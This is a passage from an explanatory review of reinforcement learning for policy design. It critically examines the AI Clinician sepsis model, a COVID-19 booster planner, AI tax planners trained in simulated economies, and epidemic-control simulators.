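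But the method works only if the calendar affects deaths through lockdowns alone. If the committee also issues advice on masks when it meets, the method attributes the effect of the masks to lockdowns. A planner that decides every week also needs a source of accidental variation for every decision, including those in situations where officials never hesitated.

When neither correction is available, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the missing information influenced decisions, then calculate the best and worst results consistent with the records, called *sensitivity bounds*. Namkoong and colleagues set the limit, $\Gamma$, on the ratio between the odds of an action under any two values of the hidden factor. In the lockdown example, the odds of a lockdown are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in a surge and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in a calm week, so $\Gamma$ is 16. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust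 Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the odds under each hidden value with the overall odds. Officials lock down half the time overall, so the overall odds are 1 and $\Gamma$ is 4 under this definition. Because the same behavior can produce different values, published values of $\Gamma$ are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

Using Kallus and Zhou's definition for a single week, the bounds in the example are:

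| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Implied chance of lockdown in any week | Average deaths if always locked down | Average deaths if never locked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 50% | 50.4 | 36 |
| 2 | 33–67% | 45.6–52.8 | 32–44 |
| 4 (the truth) | 20–80% | 36–54 | 30–60 |

At the true limit of 4 the ranges overlap, so the analyst learns that the records cannot settle the question, which is much better than a confident mistake. But the ranges begin to overlap only when $\Gamma$ reaches about 2.1, so an analyst who assumed a limit of 2 would conclude that lockdowns increase deaths and that this finding is robust to hidden confounding. The analyst cannot learn the right limit from the records, so someone has to choose it from knowledge of how officials decide.

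Bounds for a series of decisions require further assumptions. Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden information affected only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives. In a simulated hospital with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, their method could still show that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed limit on $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound could no longer do so at 1.75. Those simulations lasted at most five steps, and beyond about ten steps there were too few matching records. In their simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher, even though $\Gamma$ was only 2. Their bounds correctly showed that hidden confounding could explain the apparent advantage.

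Kallus and Zhou allow a hidden factor to influence every decision in an endless series, provided that past actions don't affect that factor. A patient's income or attitude to risk might qualify, but a surge does not, because a lockdown this week makes a surge next week less likely. They warn that without this assumption, the bounds may have to widen exponentially with the number of decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that, in a simulated sepsis ward, one estimate of a rule's value fell from 0.53 with no allowance for hidden influences to 0.34 with a limit of four.

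### The AI Clinician

The best-studied attempt to learn from past decisions concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented an RL program that recommends doses of both. Its task is easier than a government's because it advises on individual patients rather than populations. Hospitals have tens of thousands of patient records, and one patient's dose does not normally affect another patient's survival.

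Komorowski and colleagues built the program from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American hospital. Every four hours it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations. The reward is 100 points if the patient survives and −100 if they die. The researchers trained 500 versions, kept the one with the best worst-case estimate, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Off-policy evaluation estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. On average it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations.

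Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions in the same paper, a rule of giving no drugs to anybody also scored higher than the doctors. When that rule is scored, every patient who received a drug gets a weight of zero, which leaves only people who were never very ill. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same effect, because when it disagreed with doctors about a difficult patient who then died, the death barely counted against it.

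Gottesman and colleagues had described this problem a few months before the AI Clinician's publication. Their group included three of the AI Clinician's creators and used the same hospital database and a similar design. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of 25 had treatment histories that fully matched the learned rule. Those patients stayed in intensive care for about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 hours for all patients. In one of their evaluations, the rule of never treating anyone scored best. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a later sepsis study, makes the same criticism and does not use statistical off-policy evaluation.

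Gottesman and colleagues also tested the other kind of evidence, the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the program's advice. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. But they also got a U shape when they replaced the program's recommendations with random doses or with no treatment. Very ill patients get large doses and often die, and most recommended doses are small, so a large gap is mainly a sign of severe illness. Researchers still use comparisons of this type. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes an RL system trained on more than 3,500 patients and validated on nearly 11,000 others. In the validation group, patients whose care matched the system's recommendations had lower mortality. The strength of this evidence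 depends on how completely the researchers adjusted for how ill each patient was.

The AI Clinician's creators replied to Jeter and colleagues in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug rule's score was misleading, but said the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. They called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

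This answers the criticism that the program was effectively a no-treatment rule. It doesn't make the comparison of 84.5 with 56.9 valid, because the weights still score each rule on a different mix of patients. Even according to the reply, "little inference can be drawn" about who was right when the program and the doctors disagree, and those are the only cases where the program could be useful.

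One of the weaker criticisms came from Jeter and colleagues, whose own version left a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated for hours. They had trained it on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one patient's chart from a different model proves little. A criticism of the four-hour intervals has held up better. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same interval, the summary may show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving the drug. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that rules trained on such fixed intervals adapt poorly to irregular ones, and that testing on past records grouped into the same intervals did not reveal this weakness.

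Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician's results as support for using vasopressors early and sparing fluids. The ARISE FLUIDS trial (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) later tested that general strategy by randomly assigning 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. The first group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours. This did not improve the trial's main outcome, as the median patient in both groups had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital after 90 days, and the difference was very unlikely to exceed three days either way. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the first group and 5.0% of the second. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician itself, which tailors doses to each patient and might still be right about who needs less fluid.

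No randomised trial appears to have tested whether following the AI Clinician saves lives. Veeva's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study with 64 participants in which intensive-care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how critical care physicians choose treatments after seeing AI advice, and grades their choices against experts' ratings instead of patients' outcomes. Researchers also continue to develop new methods on old data. For example, *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds conservative recommendations and written explanations, and evaluates them on two databases of past patients.

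### A planner for COVID-19 boosters

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Public Health Policy by Digital Twin Microsimulation and Q-learning*, applied similar methods to the question of when different groups of adults should receive their first COVID-19 booster. They trained a neural network on monthly records of 81,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital from March 2020 to June 2022 to predict each person's infections in the following month. They used this network, which they call a digital twin, as a simulator to train a Q-learning planner. Each month, the planner decided whether to give a booster based on a person's age, use of immune-suppressing drugs and time since the second dose.

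The planner earned a higher reward than the booster timing in the real records, giving everyone a booster in a randomly chosen month, or giving no boosters. Ma and colleagues conclude that actual practice was suboptimal and that their rule could have improved it. But they scored all four options in the same simulator they had used to train the planner. If the network overestimates how well boosters work, that error also inflates the planner's score.

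Ma and colleagues support the simulator by showing that it reproduces the observed infection rates. For example, severe infections occurred at a rate of 1.06 per 1,000 in both the simulation and the records. A simulator fitted to the lockdown example would also match its records (50.4 deaths in lockdown weeks and 36 in the others) but would still be wrong about what lockdowns do. Ma and colleagues also checked that the simulated future depends only on the present situation, as Q-learning requires. They ran this check on simulated data, so it cannot detect a cause missing from the real records.

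The article's main text doesn't discuss confounding, although the network takes account of many possible confounders, including age, sex, race, other illnesses, earlier hospital visits and the dominant variant of the virus. Confounding matters here because it makes the raw figures misleading. The rate of severe infection was 0.73 per 1,000 among people with two doses, 0.85 with three and 1.00 with four. Boosters probably did not cause the increase, since older and sicker people were more likely to get them. The simulator predicts a rate of 0.32 for people with four doses instead of 1.00, and Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of data on such groups.

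The list of inputs omits other likely confounders. People who seek out a booster may also avoid crowds or wear masks, so the network would attribute the effects of their caution to the booster. People who get one because they work with infected patients would bias the estimate the other way. Sensitivity bounds would have shown how strong such influences must be to change the recommendations. The sensitivity checks that Ma and colleagues report in the main text vary the discount factor and the age groups, and add sex to the planner's information. The simulator also follows each person separately, so it leaves out any protection a booster gives to others.

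The cost of a booster raises a similar problem. Ma and colleagues set it at about 0.04 of a severe infection, because 0.04% of people died within 30 days of a booster and 1.05% within 30 days of a severe infection. But some people die in any 30-day period, and the calculation treats all deaths after a booster as if the booster had caused them. The reward is

$$R = -I\,(1 + \alpha a)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the person has a severe infection in the next month and 0 otherwise, $a$ is 1 if they receive a booster, and $\alpha$ is the booster's cost. As written, the formula charges for the booster only when a severe infection follows. If every booster cost 0.04, it would have to prevent 40 severe infections per 1,000 people to be worthwhile. At the monthly rate of 0.73 per 1,000 among people with two doses, even a perfect booster would need more than four years to do that, and the planner would probably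 recommend none.

With a cost of 0.04, the planner recommends a booster for every adult group five to six months after the second dose. A health department could write that rule without RL. The planner's advantage over "boosters for everyone" may come mostly from timing, since the comparison gave people their booster in a random month, often much later. At a cost of 0.05, the recommendations differ between groups in ways that are hard to explain. Among people aged 30 to 50, the planner recommends a longer wait for those on immune-suppressing drugs than for others, but among people aged 50 to 65 it recommends the opposite. This could reflect noise in the training or confounding in the records, and only a randomized trial of early boosters could show whether either recommendation helps.

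## Tax design in simulated economies

A planner trained in a simulated economy does not need tax records, which have the same weaknesses as the hospital records used for the booster planner. The best-known example is the AI Economist, built by Zheng and colleagues. Researchers often reuse parts of it in later tax planners or use it as a benchmark.

### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The economy is a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four workers or 40 by 40 for ten. Workers move around it, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house uses up one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. Workers with little skill learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learn to buy materials and build, without being assigned these occupations.

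A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner observes market prices, everyone's possessions and the previous year's incomes. Like a real government, it cannot observe skill, so it cannot distinguish a talented worker who works little from a less talented one who works hard.

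Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two different objectives. One is equality multiplied by productivity:

$$\text{swf} = \left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}(C)\right)\times\sum_{i} C_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers, $C_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has, and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. The first factor is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. If four workers have 10, 10, 20 and 60 coins, the Gini index is 0.4, equality is 0.47 and the score is 47. A tax that shrinks the economy by 10% still raises the score if it increases equality by more than about 11%.

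The other objective is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, which rise with money and fall with effort:

$$\text{swf} = \sum_i \omega_i u_i, \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i}$$

A worker with 10 coins counts six times as much as a worker with 60.

### Training workers and planner together

The workers and the planner all learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable. Workers that have not yet learned to earn money spend effort moving around for little income. If taxes take most of that income, they learn to stand still, and the planner learns nothing useful about taxes from them.

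Zheng and colleagues dealt with this using *curriculum learning*, which introduces difficulties gradually. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the cost of effort rose slowly to its full level. Then taxes began, with a cap on the top rate that also rose slowly. Early in this second phase, the researchers made the planner choose its rates largely at random by adding a bonus for randomness to its training objective. This let the workers learn to respond to many different schedules before the planner started to look for a good one. When the researchers removed the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

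Training with taxes lasted a billion steps, equivalent to millions of tax years. The planner therefore optimises for behaviour after everyone has adjusted, and the simulation gives little guidance on the first few years after a reform, when most people are still working out what changed.

### The Saez benchmark

The main comparison is with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Suppose a government raises the marginal rate by one point on income between 100 and 101 coins. Everyone who earns more than that pays slightly more tax, and their reward for an extra hour of work stays the same. People who earn about 100 coins, however, now keep less of any extra income, so they work less and the government loses tax on what they would have earned. The best rate balances the revenue gained from the first group against the revenue lost from the second:

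$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

In this formula, $\tau(z)$ is the marginal rate at income $z$, and $G(z)$ is the weight the government gives to people who earn more than $z$, relative to the average person. The term $a(z)$ is large when many people earn about $z$ compared with the number who earn more. The *elasticity* $e(z)$ measures how strongly income responds to taxes. If it is 0.5, a 1% rise in the share of extra income that people keep raises their income by 0.5%.

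Zheng and colleagues first checked their planner against the formula in an economy where the formula is known to be right. A hundred workers each chose their hours once, and no worker's choice affected another's. The planner produced nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

In the economy of wood and stone, no formula gives the correct answer. There the planner did better than the Saez tax on both objectives, in the layout that Zheng and colleagues studied most closely:

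| Objective | Gain over Saez, 4 workers | Gain over Saez, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of utilities | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers tuned the Saez tax by trying many elasticities and keeping the one that gave the best result, but it was otherwise a weak baseline. They had capped building skill, which removed the long tail of very high incomes found in real countries and led the formula to produce a regressive schedule, with lower marginal rates on high incomes. A version of the American federal schedule often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers, so the 8.6% gain may overstate the improvement over the best existing alternative. In one of the six layouts, the planner's advantage over the American schedule on this objective was not statistically significant.

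Both gains were also smaller with ten workers than with four. This might be because a single skilled builder dominates a market of four people, so the effects that the Saez formula ignores are unusually strong there. Two population sizes are too few to predict what would happen with millions of workers.

### A loophole and a misleading elasticity

The planner's schedule for four workers had its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on either side, so it was neither progressive nor regressive. High earners learned to exploit this by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

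A simpler schedule shows why uneven earnings can lower a worker's tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned each year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax (50 + 50), while one who earns 200 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60 (50 + 10). If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 20 coins (10 + 10) and the uneven earner pays 60 (10 + 50), so concentrating income in one year raises the tax. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no such tax gaming under the progressive American schedule. The AI Economist's schedule lost revenue to gaming but still collected more than the others.

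The simulation also revealed a problem with the usual way of applying the Saez formula. Zheng and colleagues ran the four-worker economy under a range of flat taxes and estimated the elasticity by regression, as an economist might with real data, which gave about 0.87. But when they tried different elasticities in the formula, welfare was highest at about 3. If $G$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the formula's tax rate from 31% to 12%.

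They attribute this to the formula's assumption that each worker responds independently. When the rate on the second-highest bracket goes up, the most skilled worker builds less and buys less wood and stone. The price of materials falls, so gatherers whose incomes are far from that bracket also earn less. The formula includes the builder's lost income but not the gatherers', so it gives too high a rate unless someone enters an exaggerated elasticity. An elasticity of 3 is therefore a correction factor and shouldn't be read as a measurement of how strongly anyone responds to taxes.

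These knock-on effects may not explain the whole gap. The regression used the workers' total income, so it should have captured some of these effects, and the formula also ignores tax gaming. Still, the example shows that a finance ministry could estimate an elasticity competently, apply the standard formula correctly and end up with the wrong tax. The size of the error depends on how much one group's spending affects another group's income, which a ministry can't learn about its own country from a market of four people.

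### Schedules that fit one world

Zheng and colleagues trained planners in twelve settings, made up of six combinations of layout and worker population, each with the two objectives. Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar tax schedules, with a median distance of 0.15 between them, compared with 0.57 between schedules from different settings. If this is the Euclidean distance between two lists of seven rates, 0.15 equals a difference of about 6 percentage points in every bracket, and 0.57 about 22 points.

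Some changes between settings were large reversals. In one layout, water divides the map into a half with both materials and a half with only stone. When the two most skilled workers started in the richer half, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the poorer half, it did the opposite. Zheng and colleagues say these worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, and they regard the differences as evidence that the method adapts well.

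That is a fair description of the method, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to take tax rates from a simulator. Changing who lives near the wood was enough to reverse part of the schedule, and any model of a real economy will contain many errors at least that large. The researchers also measured each planner's performance over the last 3,000 runs of its own training, so the results provide little evidence of how a schedule would perform in a world other than the one it was designed for.

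Zheng and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They adjusted skills and effort costs so that incomes roughly matched the American distribution in 2018, but they say the simulation is not grounded in real-world data. They also warn that somebody could use a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system.

### Realistic data and impossible growth

Later researchers tried to make the economy more realistic. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grid with a standard economic model in which households work, save and face unpredictable changes in their earning power. The simulator includes a firm, a bank, and taxes on wealth and spending as well as income, and it can simulate 10,000 households. Its starting values come from a 2022 survey of American household finances.

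Mi and colleagues report that households trained with one of their algorithms in the TaxAI simulator show "tax evasion behavior". These households paid less tax and had higher utility than households following two simpler strategies, but they paid less because they worked and consumed less. Households in TaxAI decide only how much to work and save, and they cannot conceal income. A regulator who took "tax evasion" literally might wrongly think that the simulator could test a tax schedule against fraud.

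In 2024 an overlapping team, Mi, Zhao and colleagues, used TaxAI to train a new planner. Their paper, *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, treats taxation as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The government sets taxes, the households learn their best response, the government adjusts, and the cycle repeats. Tracking how every household affects every other would take too much computation, so each household instead responds to the overall distribution of households, a shortcut called a *mean field* approximation.

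The planner's objective was economic growth, and the reported gains are enormous. With 100 households, GDP per head was about four times as high as under the Saez tax and nearly 20 times as high as under the American schedule:

| Tax system | GDP per head, 100 households | GDP per head, 1,000 households | Years the economy lasted (100 / 1,000 households) | Social welfare, 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
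| No taxes | 137,000 | 141,000 | 1 / 1 | 33.0 |
| American schedule | 488 billion | 141,000 | 290 / 1 | 94.2 |
| Saez tax | 2.3 trillion | 635 billion | 300 / 101 | 73.8 |
| AI Economist, pre-trained on real behaviour | 4.2 trillion | not available | 300 / not available | 97.2 |
| Mean field planner | 9.6 trillion | 11.0 trillion | 300 / 300 | 96.9 |

Part of the gain could come from compound growth. Runs last up to 300 years, and over that time an extra half a percentage point of annual growth multiplies income by more than four, and an extra full point by about 20. The planner's advantage is large but not implausible if the figures describe the end of a run.

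The simulated GDP levels are absurdly high, though. If the unit is the dollar, as the American survey data suggest, a dozen average households under the mean field planner produce about as much as the entire world does today. The source of such growth is unclear, because the published description of TaxAI has no technological progress and each additional unit of capital adds less output than the one before. In the 2023 experiments with the same simulator, the best algorithms reached a GDP per head of about 17 million with 100 households, and a year later the figures were hundreds of thousands of times higher.

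The American schedule's results are just as strange. The economy lasts 290 years with 100 households but fails after one year with 1,000, though no real tax system stops working because the population grew. At 1,000 households, GDP per head under Mi and colleagues' planner is 78 million times that under the American schedule, and they interpret this wider gap as a sign that their method's advantage grows with population. More likely, the simulator ended the run for a technical reason. In a related simulator described below, a run stops when capital, household assets or inequality breaks a preset limit, or when the numbers become invalid.

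The planner's twentyfold increase in GDP raises social welfare by less than 3% over the American schedule, and the pre-trained AI Economist achieves slightly higher welfare than the planner with less than half the GDP. Without pre-training, the AI Economist's economy fails after one year, so beating that version mostly shows that the new method's households had learned to keep the economy running.

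Mi and colleagues also replaced some simulated households with ones trained to imitate real households' decisions. GDP per head was lower when more of the population behaved this way, and the researchers conclude that a government should encourage real households to adopt the strategy that the other simulated households learned. But a government cannot choose its citizens' strategies, so the result with imitative households is more relevant to policy and is a reason to discount the headline figures further.

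The reported results are decent evidence that the training method finds stable behaviour inside the simulator. *Exploitability*, which is zero when nobody could gain by changing only their own strategy, was 0.002 for the full method with 100 households and 3.2 when the researchers removed the leader-follower updates. Low exploitability doesn't show that the simulator is a good model of an economy, and GDP figures of this size suggest that it isn't.

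### Citizens made from language models

The workers in these economies care only about money and effort. Large language models can play a described character, so they can be used to simulate people with opinions. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 workers skills and biographies based on American census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. The workers choose their hours, and another copy of the language model acts as the planner. Because its neural network stays fixed, the planner learns only from its instructions, which list the tax schedules it has tried and the welfare that followed.

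The abstract says the planner improved welfare over Saez solutions, but the paper's results show the reverse. With the seven American brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the actual American one, while the "Saez" schedule raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues found the "Saez" schedule by starting from the language model's own solution, trying changes around it and keeping the best. The comparison therefore shows that the planner missed a better schedule close to its own, not that economic theory outperformed it.

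The 93% gain also depends on the size of a penalty that Karten and colleagues chose. Each worker judges whether the tax system is acceptable given their biography, and an unhappy worker loses a fixed amount of utility. The penalty is set so that one badly set bracket cuts utility in half. A planner could therefore roughly double welfare just by making unhappy workers satisfied, even if nobody's income changed. In the example they plot, a worker's utility starts well below what money and effort alone would give, and nearly reaches that level by the end.

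*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also used language models for both the government and its citizens. Fifty households decided how much to work and spend over 120 months, and the government adjusted taxes to balance equality and productivity. After the first 40 months, the government's taxes began to produce a higher product of equality and productivity than the Saez tax, the American tax schedule or no tax.

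The most informative result is that the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity of the four, whereas in the AI Economist's simulation it always had the highest. Wang and colleagues present their result as more realistic. The difference plausibly arises because weak demand in their economy pushes down prices and wages, so giving money to people who will spend it can raise output. In the AI Economist's simulation, anyone who builds a house gets paid for it, so demand for houses never runs short. Economists have argued for generations about which of these descriptions fits which circumstances. Training a planner in a simulator cannot settle that argument, because the designer has already built in one of the descriptions.

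Language models also make it harder to see what a simulator assumes. In the AI Economist, a critic can read the utility function and object to it. When a language model simulates a nurse or a restaurant owner, the assumptions about how such people respond to taxes come from its training text, and nobody has written them down. Better models won't necessarily help. Karten and colleagues used a small 2024 model for most of their work, and found that it reached 90% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. This shows that a stronger model searches better, but it doesn't establish that its simulated nurses work the hours that real nurses would.

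An alternative is to estimate each citizen's hidden skills or preferences from their behaviour. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this, then used that model to train a planner. They report higher rewards with less interaction than competing methods on tasks that include tax design. Their citizens were also simulated. To use the method on a real population, a government would have to experiment with people's taxes or rely on historical records, which are subject to confounding.

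### The same economy with different taxes

Even if a simulator were accurate, training might not produce a unique answer. Rawat warns that RL algorithms are sensitive to their starting point and settings, and small programming choices can determine whether training converges.

Repeated runs of the AI Economist ended with similar tax schedules, which is somewhat reassuring. But the runs differed only in their random numbers. Each began with the same skills and followed the same curriculum, starting with workers who had never paid tax. Real reforms always affect people who have already lived under a tax system. If the simulated workers had spent their whole lives under high taxes, they might have developed other habits, and the planner might then have settled on other rates.

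A 2026 experiment shows how much can depend on the training method. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulated several governments that compete for capital. Investment flows out of any territory whose capital tax is above the average and into those below it. This is an important addition, since the governments in the other simulators never have to worry that money will leave the country. Guo and colleagues trained the governments and households with their own algorithm, MGPPO, and with three standard ones. With two governments, the results were as follows, where the tax, spending and saving figures are settings on a normalised scale:

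| Algorithm | Income tax | Government spending | Household saving | Average consumption (thousands) | Average GDP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 4% | 98% | 16% | 26.0 | 5.16 |
| MGPPO | 8% | 97% | 20% | 24.8 | 5.37 |
| MAPPO | 39% | 49% | 68% | 9.4 | 5.32 |
| MAA2C | 41% | 51% | 58% | 12.0 | 5.35 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that MGPPO's GDP is 4.1% higher than IPPO's and that inequality is about 5% lower. MGPPO's GDP is less than 1% higher than that of the other two algorithms, and with five governments it is the lowest of the four. They acknowledge that their method involves a trade-off. They compare it only with other algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these governments would do better than the Saez tax or a real tax schedule.

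The algorithms produced two quite different societies with almost the same GDP. In one, the income tax setting is low, government spending is high and households save little. In the other, the tax setting is several times higher, and households save most of what they can and consume less than half as much. These could be two equilibria of the same game, or some of the algorithms may have stopped before reaching one. A government that ran only one algorithm would see a stable result and have no reason to suspect that the other outcome existed.

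TaxAI's own tests support the same conclusion. When Mi, Zhang and colleagues trained seven RL algorithms to maximise social welfare among 100 households, the welfare scores ranged from about 1,000 to 3,700, and GDP per head from 1 million to 17 million, even though the simulator and objective were the same. Because each algorithm trained the households as well as the government, the differences reflect how well the simulated households learned to live in the economy as much as how well the government taxed them.

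### From simulator to tax law

These results support some uses of simulated economies much better than others. The tax rates that the simulations produce are the least useful part. They change with the layout of the map, the number of households, the training algorithm and the designer's view of whether taxes raise or lower output, and a real finance ministry would be unsure about the equivalent of each.

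A mechanism found in a simulator is useful because economists can look for it elsewhere. The AI Economist suggests that taxes on high earners can lower their suppliers' incomes, and that elasticity estimates can miss this effect. Researchers could check records of what firms pay their suppliers before and after a tax change to see whether the effect occurs and is large enough to matter.

The most useful results of these simulations are the loopholes they reveal, because people can check them without trusting the simulator. Once simulated workers have found that uneven earnings reduce their tax bill, anyone can confirm it with the arithmetic above, and a tax lawyer can say whether the law allows it. A ministry could therefore train simulated taxpayers against a tax schedule drafted by humans and fix any loopholes they exploit. But even if they find none, the schedule may still have a loophole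 that depends on something the simulation does not let them do, such as hiding income.

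## Epidemic control in simulated outbreaks

Researchers who simulate epidemics have an advantage over those who simulate tax systems, because they can compare their results with real outbreaks, and most do. But a simulator that closely reproduces a past outbreak can still give a planner wrong predictions about measures that nobody took at the time.

### Two kinds of simulator

A *compartmental model* sorts the population into groups and calculates how many people move between them each day. The usual version, SEIR, has four groups: susceptible people ($S$), exposed people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on ($E$), infectious people ($I$), and people who have recovered or died ($R$).

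$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\sigma E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\rho I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\rho I$$

Here $N$ is the population and $\beta$ is the transmission rate. On average, people spend $1/\sigma$ days in the exposed group and $1/\rho$ days in the infectious group. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, each infectious person infects $R_0=\beta/\rho$ others. If $\beta$ is 0.5 per day and people stay infectious for five days, $R_0$ is 2.5. At that value, the outbreak starts to shrink once 60% of people have caught the disease, or sooner if restrictions lower $\beta$.

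The modeller attaches a planner by giving each restriction level its own transmission rate, $\beta$. The planner picks a level, the program runs the equations with that $\beta$ for about a simulated week, and the planner receives the new counts and its reward.

An *agent-based model* simulates each person separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) uses one in which every person has an age, a home and a daily routine, and can catch the virus from people in the same place at the same hour. The paper's planner closes places and limits gatherings, and the spread of the disease then depends on who still meets whom. Researchers can study more specific measures this way, but they have to supply many more numbers, and the program runs more slowly. A simulated hour takes about 20 times as long with 10,000 people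 as with 1,000.

### What a good fit can show

Bolshov and Chumachenko searched four databases in December 2025 and found 512 records. Ten met their criteria, and they found three more in reference lists. Six of the thirteen studies use compartmental models, six use agent-based models and one combines the two. The search terms favoured agent-based work, so the review probably missed many compartmental studies.

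The thirteen research teams checked their simulators in different ways:

| Main check on the simulator | Studies |
|---|---|
| It reproduced a past outbreak's curve, total or peak date | 7 |
| It predicted data that the researchers had held back | 2 |
| It matched another epidemic model | 2 |
| Its population matched census and travel surveys | 1 |
| An invented outbreak behaved sensibly in it | 1 |

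Reproducing a past epidemic curve is weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Suppose a government always closed schools and offices together, and this halved transmission. One modeller assumes that closing schools cuts transmission by 40% and closing offices cuts the rest by 17%. Another assumes the reverse. Both models fit the past equally well, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. A planner then considers closing only the schools when each infected person infects 1.5 others. In the first model that number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, while in the second it falls to about 1.25 and the outbreak keeps growing.

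Testing these models on held-out data would not show which is right either, if the government always closed schools and offices together. A more useful test would use data from a period when only one measure changed, for reasons unrelated to the outbreak.

Bolshov and Chumachenko report that the learned rules beat the alternatives in all thirteen studies, but they did not assess the studies' quality. Some of the results are hard to believe. In a simulation of King County, Washington, which has 2.2 million people, a planner ended a COVID-19 epidemic in 41 days with six days of lockdown and no vaccine. The other strategies took 118 to 141 days and needed longer lockdowns. The simulated epidemic may have ended so easily because the model left out something that kept the real one going, such as travellers who bring the virus back.

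### School closures and the best possible schedule

Even with a perfect simulator, training might not find the best rule. *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (Libin, Moonens and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a problem small enough to solve by trying every possible answer.

One study modelled pandemic influenza in Great Britain's 379 administrative districts. Each district has its own SEIR model with four age groups, and commuters carry the virus between districts. Every week the planner opens or closes a district's schools, up to a total of two, four or six weeks of closure. Closing schools replaces term-time contact rates with holiday rates, both taken from an internet survey of social contacts. The reward is the negative of the number of new infections, so it includes no penalty for closing schools, and only the cap on total weeks limits closures.

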